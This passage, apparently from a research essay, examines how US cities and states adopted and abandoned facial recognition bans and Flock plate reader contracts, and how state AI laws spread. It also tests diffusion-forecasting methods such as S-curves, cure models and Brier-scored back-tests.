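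There seems to be no later count of bans alone. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from a trade body for companies that sell such systems, lists 13 states and 23 localities, but it includes laws that only regulate the technology. Some refusals since then have not been laws. In February 2026, Milwaukee's police banned the software "for now" after a hearing that more than 60 residents attended (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). A police department can reverse that kind of ban without asking the council.

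Several governments loosened their facial recognition rules soon after adopting them. Vermont exempted some software for investigating exploitation and human trafficking in May 2021, months after its ban, according to the Security Industry Association's *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021). Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, and New Orleans lifted its ban the same month. California's temporary ban on the software in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022 after the state Senate failed to make it permanent.

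A common cause is more likely to explain the timing of the repeals than spread from one place to the next. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, attributed the reversals to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. Reported homicides in New Orleans were 67% higher over two years than over the previous two. National campaigners also opposed the repeals. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged the New Orleans council to keep its ban. The city had adopted the ban after its police admitted that they had hidden their use of the software for years.

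Police did not always regain unrestricted use of facial recognition after a state or city repealed its ban. Tech Policy Press' *Status of state laws on facial recognition surveillance* classified 15 states by how strictly they limited police use in 2024. Two barred only the combination with body cameras, six had one stronger limit, such as a warrant requirement, and seven had several. Virginia, which had repealed its ban two years earlier, was among the seven. Police also don't always follow the rules that replace a ban. According to Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, a live programme was still running in April 2026 although officials had claimed they had paused it.

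### Distance, politics or campaigners

A list from 2021, republished by The Cyber Post, shows two clusters of places with bans or limits. The four Californian cities with bans (San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda) are all on San Francisco Bay, and several more places were in Massachusetts. The rest were scattered: Portland in Oregon, Portland in Maine, Jackson in Mississippi, Madison, Minneapolis, New Orleans and Pittsburgh.

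California has more than 480 cities, about 100 of them in the Bay Area. If four cities had adopted bans at random, the chance that all four would be in the Bay Area is about 0.2%. The cluster is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect shared politics rather than copying, because the Bay Area is among the most liberal parts of the state. Politics explains the scattered cases better than distance does. Jackson and Pittsburgh are hundreds of miles from both clusters, but both vote heavily Democratic. In *Cities are weighing the dangers and benefits of facial recognition* (Kaste, 2021), a critic of bans who works at a technology think tank said they had succeeded only in a handful of liberal cities.

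Campaign networks could explain both the clusters and the scattered cities. Campus Safety's *Campuses, Law Enforcement Reckon with Facial Recognition Bans* credits coalitions led by the ACLU with most of the local bans. The same organisations promoted laws that require a council to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it, and New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* counted 14 cities with such laws, including San Francisco and Madison. A campaigner who has won in one city can reuse the draft and witnesses in the next, and will probably choose cities with sympathetic councils. Nobody seems to have used adoption dates to distinguish the three explanations. Comparing the ordinances' wording, as Memon and colleagues did with school guidance, would at least show how much of it came from the campaigners' drafts.

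### How many places have dropped Flock

Bans on facial recognition levelled off at around 20 places. Plate reader cancellations passed that number in 2025 and then rose much faster. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the plate reader company Flock since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Of these, 165 did so in the first eight months of 2026, including 90 in August alone. The group's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions.

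The Institute for Justice's list, which covers all suppliers and leaves out pauses, shows almost the same surge. Its 284 entries divide as follows.

| Period | Cancellations listed |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 |
| January to May 2026 | 31 |
| June | 5 |
| July | 22 |
| August | 86 |
| September | 89 |
| 1 to 22 October | 30 |

The rate fell in October from about three a day to fewer than one and a half. Some of the drop may reflect delays in adding cases, and large cities were still leaving Flock Safety in November. Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 on 9 November not to renew its contract (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). A week later, San Diego's council voted unanimously to end its contract.

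Flock told TechSpot that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, but did not say how many new customers it had. Its statement and the surge in cancellations can both be true.

Flock has more than 5,000 communities as customers, so it could lose 165 and still keep about 97% of them. If 165 is the right number of losses, a ratio of ten new customers to each loss implies about 1,650 new customers in eight months, or roughly 200 a month. That ratio is an average over eight months, which hides what happened in the last one. With 200 new customers and 90 losses in August, the ratio for that month would be nearer two to one.

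The third is the word "nonrenewals". Only 21 of the Institute's 86 August entries are contracts that a government declined to renew or fund. Governments ended another 62 early and cancelled three before the cameras were in use. If Flock counted only nonrenewals, its figure would leave out most of the losses, and the implied number of new customers would be far smaller.

The monthly rate of loss is more useful than either total. Five cancellations among about 5,000 customers in June is a rate of 0.1% a month, which would remove about 1% of customers in a year if it continued. The August rate of 1.7% would remove about 19%.

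A change of supplier complicates all of these counts. Denver dropped Flock in February and hired Axon to run its plate readers, with new limits on storage and federal access, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Fitchburg, Wisconsin, gave its police 120 days to find a supplier that offered more control over the data, but Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras in the same vote that ended its Flock contract. Ending a contract may not stop the recording. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments had to unplug or remove cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests.

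### Regional sequences

Many cancellations came in local clusters. The dates and reasons below are from the Institute's database.

| Area | Sequence | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene, Oregon | Eugene, Springfield and Lane County, all in December 2025 | Data security in Eugene; events in Eugene, for Springfield |
| North of Seattle | Mountlake Terrace in December 2025, Lynnwood in February, Edmonds in May | Public records, then federal access |
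| San Francisco Bay and nearby coast | Santa Cruz and Los Altos Hills in January, Mountain View in February, El Cerrito in May, Albany and Half Moon Bay in September | Mostly privacy and data sharing |
| Northern Kentucky | Newport in July; Fort Mitchell, Erlanger, Independence and Fort Thomas in August | Residents' objections, constitutional concerns |
| Fond du Lac, Wisconsin | Five agencies in September | Out-of-state sharing |

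Springfield is the clearest case of one government reacting to another. It cancelled before its cameras were in use, and the database lists the revelations in neighbouring Eugene as the reason. By contrast, the five entries for the Fond du Lac agencies probably record a single decision, which the agencies announced in a joint statement.

The three cities north of Seattle adjoin one another and voted months apart, so the later councils had time to watch the earlier ones. But all three voted after University of Washington researchers published their findings on Border Patrol searches in October 2025, and each could have acted on those findings without a neighbour's example. The Bay Area cities also had a common reason to act, because California law restricts sharing plate data outside the state, and several councils learned at about the same time that outside agencies had obtained it.

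Massachusetts has 28 of the 284 entries, or 10%, but only about 2% of the country's population. This is partly because the state has hundreds of small towns with their own police forces, so there are more decisions per resident than in a state where a county sheriff covers everyone. Even so, 14 Massachusetts towns cancelled in August alone, and a resident who attended one town's hearing could easily have gone to the next.

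Florida's cluster had a more obvious cause. On 31 August the state's transport department barred plate readers from state highways, days after Governor Ron DeSantis attacked them as an invasion of privacy. Eight of the 14 Florida entries cite state policy or the loss of permits. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that many sheriffs stopped using Flock cameras altogether, although the order covered only state highways. The order therefore doesn't explain why they gave up their cameras elsewhere.

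### What set off the wave

The earliest cancellations mostly followed news about immigration enforcement. 404 Media's *Cities are covering Flock cameras with trash bags* traces many cities' doubts to reports, by 404 Media and local outlets, that the federal immigration agency was obtaining data through Flock's network. In Illinois, Oak Park and Evanston ended their contracts in August and September 2025 after a state investigation into data sharing.

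*Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) describes how Mountain View's police chief designed a pilot that prohibited out-of-state sharing and immigration searches, but an audit found that federal agencies had obtained the data anyway. The city switched off all 30 cameras, and the council ended the contract days later. Mayor Emily Ramos asked what supplier a city would allow to violate state law. A rule helped refusal to spread in this case because the council could point to a clear breach instead of arguing about privacy.

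A further prompt for cancellations came in February 2026, when Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, ran a Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs. Critics saw it as a display of surveillance, and Ring then ended its partnership with Flock. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) links several cities' cancellations to the episode, although it did not concern the performance of Flock's cameras and the advertisement had not featured the company's technology.

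By August the main subject was misuse by police officers. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, two officers resigned during an investigation that found one had searched for a former partner more than 40 times. The city later dropped the system. In San Diego, several council members changed their positions around the time it emerged that an officer might have tracked a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

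Tempe, Arizona, is the strongest evidence that councils learned from failures elsewhere. Its monthly audits had found no misuse, and Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped the police, but the city shut them down on 26 August because "the risk of misuse is too great". Three hours later nearby Cave Creek did the same, citing misuse elsewhere in Arizona and outside agencies' ability to search its data (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). Three hours is too short for Cave Creek to have been copying Tempe, so both were probably reacting to the same news.

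About 63% of Tempe's voters back Democrats, while Cave Creek leans Republican. Lago Vista, Texas, which Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, also voted unanimously to leave. Volden found that states learned more from failures in ideologically similar states, and DellaVigna and Kim found that party control best predicted the adoption of state laws. Neither pattern is visible here. Many of the places that left are small towns and villages that lack the staff of the professional legislatures Volden describes, so residents at public meetings probably spread the bad news more than officials' research did.

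Cost was a smaller factor and hard to separate from the others. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Jerome County, Idaho, said it would spend the money on deputies' salaries. Both counties decided in September, when cutting the cameras also had political advantages. A county that would have quietly renewed its contract a year earlier may have looked at the price only because residents had started asking questions.

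Contracts also made refusal easier than it was with facial recognition. A ban needs a majority to pass a permanent ordinance, whereas a contract expires unless it is renewed, and someone has to defend the renewal. In many counties the sheriff could end the contract alone.

### The case for keeping the cameras

Austin let its Flock contract lapse in June 2025. In May 2026 its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said that plate readers could have helped the police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner. Flock says more generally that when a city removes the cameras, investigations take longer and missing people may not be found. The studies of car theft did not test that claim.

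Dunwoody, Georgia, an Atlanta suburb of 51,000 people, renewed its contract instead of cancelling. Its council first postponed the decision twice over security and privacy, then negotiated extra safeguards. Mayor Lynn Deutsch told Lee that 85% of the city's crime happens in its commercial core and that the city had lost stores and hundreds of jobs to shoplifting. A council in that position loses a real benefit by cancelling, and its neighbours' cameras may still record its residents. When Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled in August, other local governments' cameras stayed up inside the city.

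Cities that keep the cameras but share data only with trusted neighbours need safeguards that work, and Mountain View's did not. Flagstaff, Arizona, removed its data from Flock's state and national networks, shared only with two local agencies and cut storage from 30 days to 14, according to Michigan Public. The city council still voted unanimously to cancel in December 2025, by which time residents did not trust even the stricter settings.

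Councils that cancelled plate readers could also change their minds if car theft surged, as New Orleans did over facial recognition when homicides rose. Unlike New Orleans, most of them ended a contract without banning the technology, so they could buy cameras again without repealing anything. The exceptions are Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, which cancelled and banned the readers at the same time.

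### Which states pass AI laws

State governments were meanwhile writing their own rules on AI. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues) examined 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. The laws covered many subjects, from study committees to limits on algorithms in insurance and hiring. The paper used an event history model to estimate each state's chance of passing its first AI law, based on 15 factors including income, unemployment, party control, and whether a bordering or ideologically similar state had already acted.

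Neither kind of neighbour had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence that neighbours don't matter, because with at most 27 adoptions and 15 factors, the model could detect only very large effects. The coefficient for bordering states was 0.86 with a standard error of 0.94. That would mean a neighbour's law multiplied the odds of adoption by 2.4, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by almost 15. In a version of the model that let states adopt more than one law, the estimate fell slightly below zero.

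The clearest predictors were economic. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65% lower odds of a state passing its first AI law. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. The pandemic may also explain this, because unemployment peaked in 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short. States where Democrats controlled the whole government had about nine times the odds of adopting a law, though the result was only marginally significant. Votes on AI bills also became more partisan over the period.

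The more recent *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers far more bills, tracking 386 across all 50 states up to October 2025, but did not test whether neighbouring states influenced one another. Bills on responsible governance, which mainly set rules and structures for government itself, passed most often, with 44 of 114 becoming law. The researchers suspect that such bills meet little ideological resistance. Bills to protect individuals had the lowest success rate. If that pattern lasts, rules on how agencies use AI may spread between states more easily than rules on private companies.

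### State limits on plate data

State rules on plate readers range from storage limits to prohibitions. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle, which leaves almost nothing for other agencies to search. California restricts who may receive the data, and Florida's order controls where cameras may be placed. On 28 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. According to The Record, he did this just before the Texas Tribune reported that a state agency had spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on a Flock network.

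Florida and Texas, both with Republican governors, acted within days of each other. One may have influenced the other, but both were already under pressure from a national scandal and local investigations into officers. Florida's order made some cameras unlawful, while Texas's only made them more expensive, so a Texas town with enough money could keep using them. El Paso and several smaller places chose to stop anyway.

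A state can also prohibit local bans. Parinandi and colleagues cite Tennessee, which barred local governments from banning self-driving vehicles. A state that did the same for police technology could stop local bans from spreading, though forcing a council to sign a contract would be harder.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Some members of Congress and the Trump administration want to limit what states can regulate, as Tennessee did with its cities. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Supporters argued that companies can't comply with 50 different sets of rules, while governors and attorneys general from both parties objected that Congress was offering no national rules to replace the state ones.

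President Trump then turned to an executive order, issued on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order cannot override a state law by itself. That requires either a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or a new statute from Congress, which had not passed one by early December 2026.

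The threat could still slow the spread of state laws, because a legislature may decline to pass a bill that would prompt a lawsuit or cost it a grant. This coercion against making rules might cause a neighbour effect to disappear from the data even if legislators were still watching one another. But the order's plan for a national law exempts state governments' own purchase and use of AI, so even if Congress adopted it in full, states could still tell their police how long to keep plate data, and cities could still decide not to buy the cameras.

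## Forecasting the next adopters from the first ones

Diffusion researchers mostly explain past adoptions, while a forecaster has to assign probabilities to future ones and name a date when anyone can check whether they happened.

1. Define the event, the places and the deadline. Nobody can score "facial recognition bans will spread". A forecaster can instead ask which states without a local ban on 31 December 2020 will have had one by the end of 2023, but still has to settle what counts as a ban. According to The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020), the council in Madison, Wisconsin, let the police keep using the software in human trafficking cases.
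2. Build the adoption record as it stood on the day of the forecast, with a date for each adopter and a list of the places that had not adopted.
3. Set a base rate, which is the share of those places that would normally adopt in a period of that length. If 40 out of 2,000 towns adopted last year, the base rate is 2% a year.
4. Adjust it for neighbours and politics by multiplying the odds. If one more adopting neighbour raises the odds by half, a town's chance goes from 2% to about 3%.
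5. Allow for places that will never adopt, and for adopters that will quit before the deadline.
6. Write the probabilities down, and after the deadline score them against a simple alternative such as "nobody else will adopt".

Most of the difficulty is in knowing how many places will never adopt, because that decides where the spread stops.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off as the places willing to adopt run out. Plotted over time, the total looks like a stretched S. Frank Bass published a formula for this in 1969 to describe sales of durable consumer goods:

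n = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

Here n is the number of new adopters in a year, N is the number that had already adopted, and m is the ceiling, the number that will ever adopt. The second bracket is the number of places that have yet to adopt, and the first is their hazard rate. In the hazard rate, p is the chance that a place adopts without any influence from the others, and q measures how much the rate rises as others adopt. Bass called q imitation, but in practice it covers any influence from earlier adopters.

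Suppose 100 towns will eventually buy a system, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. In the first year 2% of them buy, which is two towns. In the second year the hazard rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 2.8%, so 2.7 of the remaining 98 towns buy. Purchases peak at 11 in the ninth year, when about half the towns have the system, and fall to about two in the fifteenth.

Now suppose the ceiling is 200 or 1,000 towns instead, with slightly different values of p and q.

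| Ceiling (m) | p | q | Adopters after 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 | 20 | 69 | 97 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 5 | 20 | 91 | 177 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.382 | 5 | 21 | 118 | 445 |

After five years the totals differ by one town, and nobody could tell from them whether the system would reach 100 towns or 1,000. Multiplying out the formula explains why:

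n = pm + (q − p)N − qN²/m

All three rows have pm = 2 and q − p = 0.38. The ceiling has a separate effect only through the last term, which is tiny while N is small. In the fifth year, that term subtracts 0.7 of a town if the ceiling is 100 and 0.07 if it is 1,000, a difference that one postponed council vote would hide.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that this problem affects S-curves in general. Early data give much information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, so fitted curves tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current total. One paper from July 2020 forecast 14.12 million coronavirus infections worldwide, but the true number was already at least ten times higher when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes the same tendency towards low ceilings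 and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

Knowing more about the process helps when estimating a curve's ceiling from early data. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy measurements taken before the midpoint, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. Individual estimates varied much more than these averages.

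Their most serious objection applies even if the measurements are perfect. If early adopters are a different kind of place from the rest, their behaviour can't be used to predict whether the rest will follow. San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, both banned facial recognition early, and neither is much like a typical American city.

### Fewer than twenty adopters

The adjustment for neighbours has a similar weakness. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) tests how much the results of event history models depend on when the researcher stops collecting data. From a large database of state laws, the study took all 83 policies that began spreading in 1964 or later, reached at least 42 states, and took at least five years to do so. The policies ranged from abortion restrictions to rules on identity theft.

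For each policy, the researchers estimated a logit model on the first few adopters, then re-estimated it after adding each later year in which a state adopted the policy. For lotteries, the first run covered 1964 to 1973 and included the five adopters in the database by then. The second added Maine, which adopted in 1974, and the last ended in 2013 with 44 adopters. Every run included the share of neighbouring states that had the policy, the state's ideological distance from earlier adopters, and factors such as income, population and divided government.

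The estimated effect of neighbours shifted greatly until about 20 states had adopted a policy. For five policies, the coefficient from the earliest runs was around −100, which would mean that having neighbours with the policy made adoption practically impossible. A model can produce such an estimate when, for example, none of the first few adopters had a neighbour with the policy. A few coefficients changed sign as more states adopted.

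The neighbour effect was statistically significant in at least one run for only 22 of the 83 policies, or 27%. About four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even with a single run each, and repeated runs make chance passes more likely. Among the 22, significance varied from run to run.

| Policy | Neighbour effect as more states adopted |
|---|---|
| Lotteries | Not significant in the first run, significant in all later ones |
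| Tougher penalties for shoplifting | Significant only in the second run |
| Protection of sex crime victims in court | Not significant with 30 adopters, then significant, not significant with 40, significant with 48 |

Berry and Berry found that US states were more likely to adopt a lottery if their neighbours had one. Their data stopped in 1986, when 27 states had adopted. The effect persisted when 17 later adopters were added, although it shrank slowly after 1988. Its coefficient settled at around 3, so the odds of adopting a lottery were about four and a half times as high for a state where half the neighbours had one as for a state where none did.

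Hannah and Mallinson found in 2018 that medical marijuana laws had spread between ideologically similar states and not between geographic neighbours. When they repeated the analysis with more adoptions for a book published in 2024, the ideological effect disappeared. Across the 83 policies, the estimates for ideology varied less than those for neighbours, but their statistical significance was just as erratic. For laws against hazing, ideology was significant only when there were between 16 and 19 adopters. Another common type of event history model gave much the same results.

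Some estimates kept changing after 20 states had adopted a policy, and Mallinson and Jansa don't offer 20 as a safe minimum. Twenty is 40% of the states, and no one has worked out the equivalent for 12,000 police departments. Mallinson and Jansa think AI policy is worth studying from the start, provided researchers don't generalise from the first few adopters. Parinandi and colleagues' model of state AI laws included at most 27 adoptions, which put it only just past the stage at which estimates are unstable.

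A forecaster with ten adopters should estimate the neighbour effect from many older policies instead of from those ten. Mallinson and Jansa point to a compromise called partial pooling, in which each policy has its own starting rate but the model estimates shared effects from all the policies together.

Estimates that are accurate for early adopters may also be wrong for later ones. Everett Rogers divided adopters of innovations into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards, and Mallinson has adapted these groups into stages for state policy. Innovators have money and wide contacts. Early adopters follow regional or ideological leaders. The early majority deliberates for longer, and public opinion starts to push governments to adopt. The late majority gives in once most of its peers have adopted, and laggards may wait until their own politics change. Regional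 ties matter more in the first half of this process, while pressure from ideological allies matters more in the second, so a forecast that applies early coefficients to later adopters will overestimate the effect of geography.

### Policies that stopped early

Mallinson and Jansa studied 83 policies, including only those that had reached at least 42 states. That suited their purpose, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a new policy will spread that far. Researchers call studying only widely adopted policies pro-innovation bias. Mallinson and Jansa give the Health Care Compact as an example of a policy that this approach leaves out. States that joined the compact asked Congress to give them its authority over health care and the accompanying funding. Only four states, all conservative, had joined when researchers wrote about it in 2016.

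Base rates drawn from successful policies are too high for the same reason, and correcting them requires a record of failed proposals, which is rare. The Security Industry Association, which lobbies against facial recognition bans, compiled one in July 2021. It listed 17 states where bills to ban or heavily restrict the technology had failed or stalled in 2020 and 2021. Only two states, Vermont and Virginia, had passed outright bans on police use, a success rate of about one in ten. Some of the 17 later passed milder rules, and a lobby group has reason to overcount failures, but someone reading only news of successful bans would have guessed a much higher rate.

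An ordinary event history model with a constant hazard rate implies that every place adopts eventually. Cure models, which medical statisticians use when some patients will never relapse, drop that assumption. The share of places that have not adopted by time t is

U(t) = π + (1 − π) × S(t)

where π is the share that will never adopt and S(t) is the share of the others that have not adopted yet. The model estimates π along with the hazard rate, and can also estimate which places are likely to hold out.

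Suppose all 100 towns in one group are willing to adopt, and 10% of those that have not yet adopted do so each year. In another group only 50 are willing, and 20% of the remaining willing towns adopt each year. The groups have 19 and 18 adopters after two years, 65 and 45 after ten, and 96 and 50 after 30. Two years of data fit both descriptions, so a cure model has the same problem here as the Bass curve. Mallinson and Jansa think cure models are most useful once adoption has levelled off, and they warn that a place classified as never adopting may still adopt if its politics change.

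The drop in plate reader cancellations in October 2026 also fits either description. Nearly all the towns most inclined to quit may have already done so, or councils may just have been busy with elections and budgets.

### What the datasets leave out

Mallinson and Jansa took their policies from the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, which they call the broadest and most complete collection of adoption dates for any type of jurisdiction. Nothing comparable exists for cities or countries. The database covers state laws, but not contracts or police chiefs' decisions.

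The Atlas of Surveillance comes closer to what a forecaster of police technology needs, because it lists the tools that individual American police agencies use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, runs it with the University of Nevada, Reno. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), a review of local surveillance laws, reports that the Atlas had more than 6,300 entries in December 2020. It also notes that police often buy such tools without telling the public, and that even a formal request for records may not reveal them. A department missing from the Atlas may therefore still use these tools. If the total rises, some of the increase will be old purchases only recently discovered, so a curve fitted to it would partly track the efforts of researchers.

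Governments' own lists of their AI systems have similar gaps. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from 17 sources covering 72 countries. It cites a survey of 36 countries, of which 35 used AI somewhere in government. Only three required agencies to report it to a central list, and another ten had voluntary lists. Das and Guha conclude that nobody should treat the registers as complete counts.

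Das and Guha counted the systems that appeared in both a country's national register and an international one. For Britain, the national register had 133 records and the international one had 135, with only six confirmed matches. If the two were independent random samples of the same systems, that overlap would imply about 3,000 systems in total (133 × 135 ÷ 6). The same calculation for Norway, with 48 matches between lists of 179 and 65, gives about 240. These estimates are rough, because the lists are not random samples and missed matches would inflate both figures. But they suggest that Norway's register is much more complete than Britain's, and that comparing the two countries' totals would mislead a forecaster.

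The registers also give little early warning. Among records that stated a stage, only 0.3% described systems still being planned, while about half described systems in operation and 6.5% described retired ones. A forecaster could save dated copies of each register and compare them to find new entries and unannounced removals, which a single copy can't show.

### A back-test on facial recognition bans

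A back-test makes a forecast using only information available on a past date, then compares it with what happened. Facial recognition bans are well suited to back-testing because they spread quickly, their dates are public and the outcome is known.

Adoption here means that a city, town or county barred its own government from using facial recognition, even if the rule had exceptions. The data end on 31 December 2020. DeGroff and Cahn list 12 such places. They omit Oakland, whose ban CNN's *Beyond San Francisco, more cities are saying no to facial recognition* (2019) reported, and Easthampton and Madison, which the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that opposes federal power, listed at around the same time.

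| State | Bans in 2019 | Bans in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda | – |
| Massachusetts | Somerville, Brookline, Northampton | Springfield, Cambridge, Boston, Easthampton |
| Oregon | – | Portland |
| Maine | – | Portland |
| Louisiana | – | New Orleans |
| Wisconsin | – | Madison |

This total of 15 places matches the Security Industry Association's figures, which listed 18 by July 2021, including three from that year. Other counts differ. Biometric Update counted about 18 at the end of 2020, partly because lists disagree about places such as Jackson and Pittsburgh. EFF counted only 17 in mid-2022.

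The simplest forecast extends the trend. Fifteen bans passed in the 20 months from May 2019, or nine a year, which would mean 27 more by the end of 2023. An S-curve would typically have put the ceiling at about twice the total at the end of 2020, or 15 more bans. The closest comparison for a base rate is the local surveillance technology laws that the ACLU began promoting in 2016. DeGroff and Cahn counted 15 of these by the end of 2020, or three a year. At that rate, there would be nine more bans by the end of 2023.

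The actual number was five, all in 2021, according to Biometric Update's count. Axios' *Minneapolis bans police from using facial recognition tech* (2021) reported the first, in February. All three forecasts were too high, and the trend forecast was more than five times too high. Choosing the highest ceiling, as advised, would have made the S-curve forecast worse, because the spread stopped at around 20 places, well short of twice its 2020 total.

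Forecasting where the next bans would come is a harder test. At the end of 2020, 44 states had no local ban. By the end of 2023, local governments in at least three of those states had adopted one: Minneapolis in Minnesota, King County in Washington, and Baltimore in Maryland.

The Brier score measures how good such probabilities were. It is the average, across states, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the state adopted a ban and 0 if it didn't. Minnesota adopted one, so a forecaster who gave it 18% has an error of 0.82 there, which squares to 0.67. Giving 4% to Wyoming, which didn't adopt one, produces a squared error of only 0.0016. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. When few states adopt bans, even careless forecasts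 score close to zero, so the useful comparison is with a forecast of no new bans.

| Forecast made at the end of 2020 | Chance given to each of the 44 states | States expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 25% | 11 | 0.097 |
| No new states | 0% | 0 | 0.068 |
| Base rate from surveillance laws | 10% | 4 | 0.065 |
| Base rate, adjusted for borders | 12% beside a state with a ban, 9% elsewhere | 4 to 5 | 0.064 |
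| Base rate, adjusted for politics | 18% if Biden won the state in 2020, 4% if not | 4 to 5 | 0.059 |

The trend forecast uses the spread of bans to six states in 20 months, and the base rate uses the spread of surveillance laws to seven states in about five years. The border adjustment raises the odds by about half for the 16 states that border a state with a ban, in line with DellaVigna and Kim's estimate for distance. The political adjustment is based on the frozen record, in which five of the six states with bans had voted for Joe Biden, while he won half of all states.

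Extending the trend gave a worse forecast than predicting no new states. The base rate did slightly better than predicting no new states, and adding politics improved it more than adding borders did. But the best forecast beat "no new states" by only 13%, because all three new adopters had voted for Biden. Three states drawn at random from the 44 in the forecast would all have voted for Biden about 9% of the time.

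The result also depends on how "ban" is defined. Baltimore's ordinance exempted the police, so if a ban has to cover the police, Maryland no longer counts as an adopter, and the "no new states" forecast ties with the best of the other forecasts. If one of the other bans that Biometric Update counted in 2021 was in a fourth state, the order in the table would stay the same.

The forecasts in the table count every place that ever adopted a ban, even if the ban later ended. Security Today's *Baltimore Council Says No to Facial Recognition* (2021) reported that Baltimore's ban would expire at the end of 2022 unless the council extended it, and New Orleans had lifted most of its own ban by then. The forecasts could not have included a repeal rate, because the record in December 2020 contained no repeals to estimate it from.

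None of these methods could have predicted that the spread would stop in 2021. Crime rose and the politics changed, and the dates of earlier bans could not have shown either change in advance. The adjustments also ranked some places too high. New York had voted for Biden and borders Massachusetts, so a forecaster using both facts would have put it among the states most likely to adopt a ban. In November 2026 Ban the Scan, a coalition campaigning for bans in New York City and the state, still listed those bans as bills.

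This test also makes the base rate look better than it should, since it is easier to choose a sensible comparison group once you know that the bans stalled. A fairer test would fix the rules first, then apply them to several technologies and several freeze dates, including some cases where adoption spread quickly. Plate readers in 2015 would be a good choice, because the trend forecast would probably have been more accurate than the base rate.

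### Published forecasts

No published forecast of which jurisdictions will adopt a contested AI capability seems to have been scored against the outcome. The nearest work is about when state policies become national law. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) covers 170 policies that began in the states, of which 81 became national through Congress, the courts or the president.

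They first tried to predict which ones would, using 40 characteristics such as the subject of the policy and the wealth, ideology and region of the first states to adopt it. Their models were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "no". The number of states that had adopted a policy before national action was no easier to predict, since it was almost equally likely to be anywhere from one to 49.

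Connor and Clauset fitted an S-curve to the dates of the first few state adoptions and drew the threshold for national action at random from past cases. Given the first five states to allow same-sex marriage, the model ranked 2015, the year of the Supreme Court's decision, among its three likeliest years for national legalization. It gave a 39% probability that legalization would come within two years of that date. This was a back-test on a policy that they already knew had become national.

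They also made two real forecasts. They gave national legalisation of recreational marijuana by the end of 2022 a 42% chance using data from the first five states to legalise it, or 36% using all nine that had done so by July 2018. They gave "stand your ground" laws, which let people use force in self-defence without first trying to retreat, a 39% or 42% chance over the same period, depending on the data. Neither happened, so the Brier scores are between 0.13 and 0.18, compared with zero for a forecast of 0%.

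Two misses at around 40% don't discredit the method, since a well-calibrated forecaster would often have them. But the method has a flaw that could explain them. Every threshold came from the 81 policies that did become national, so the method estimated when marijuana legalisation would become national on the assumption that it would. In Connor and Clauset's data, 52% of policies never did. Multiplying the 42% forecast by the 48% of policies that did gives 20%, which would have cut the squared error from 0.18 to 0.04.

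## Applying the pattern to frontier AI

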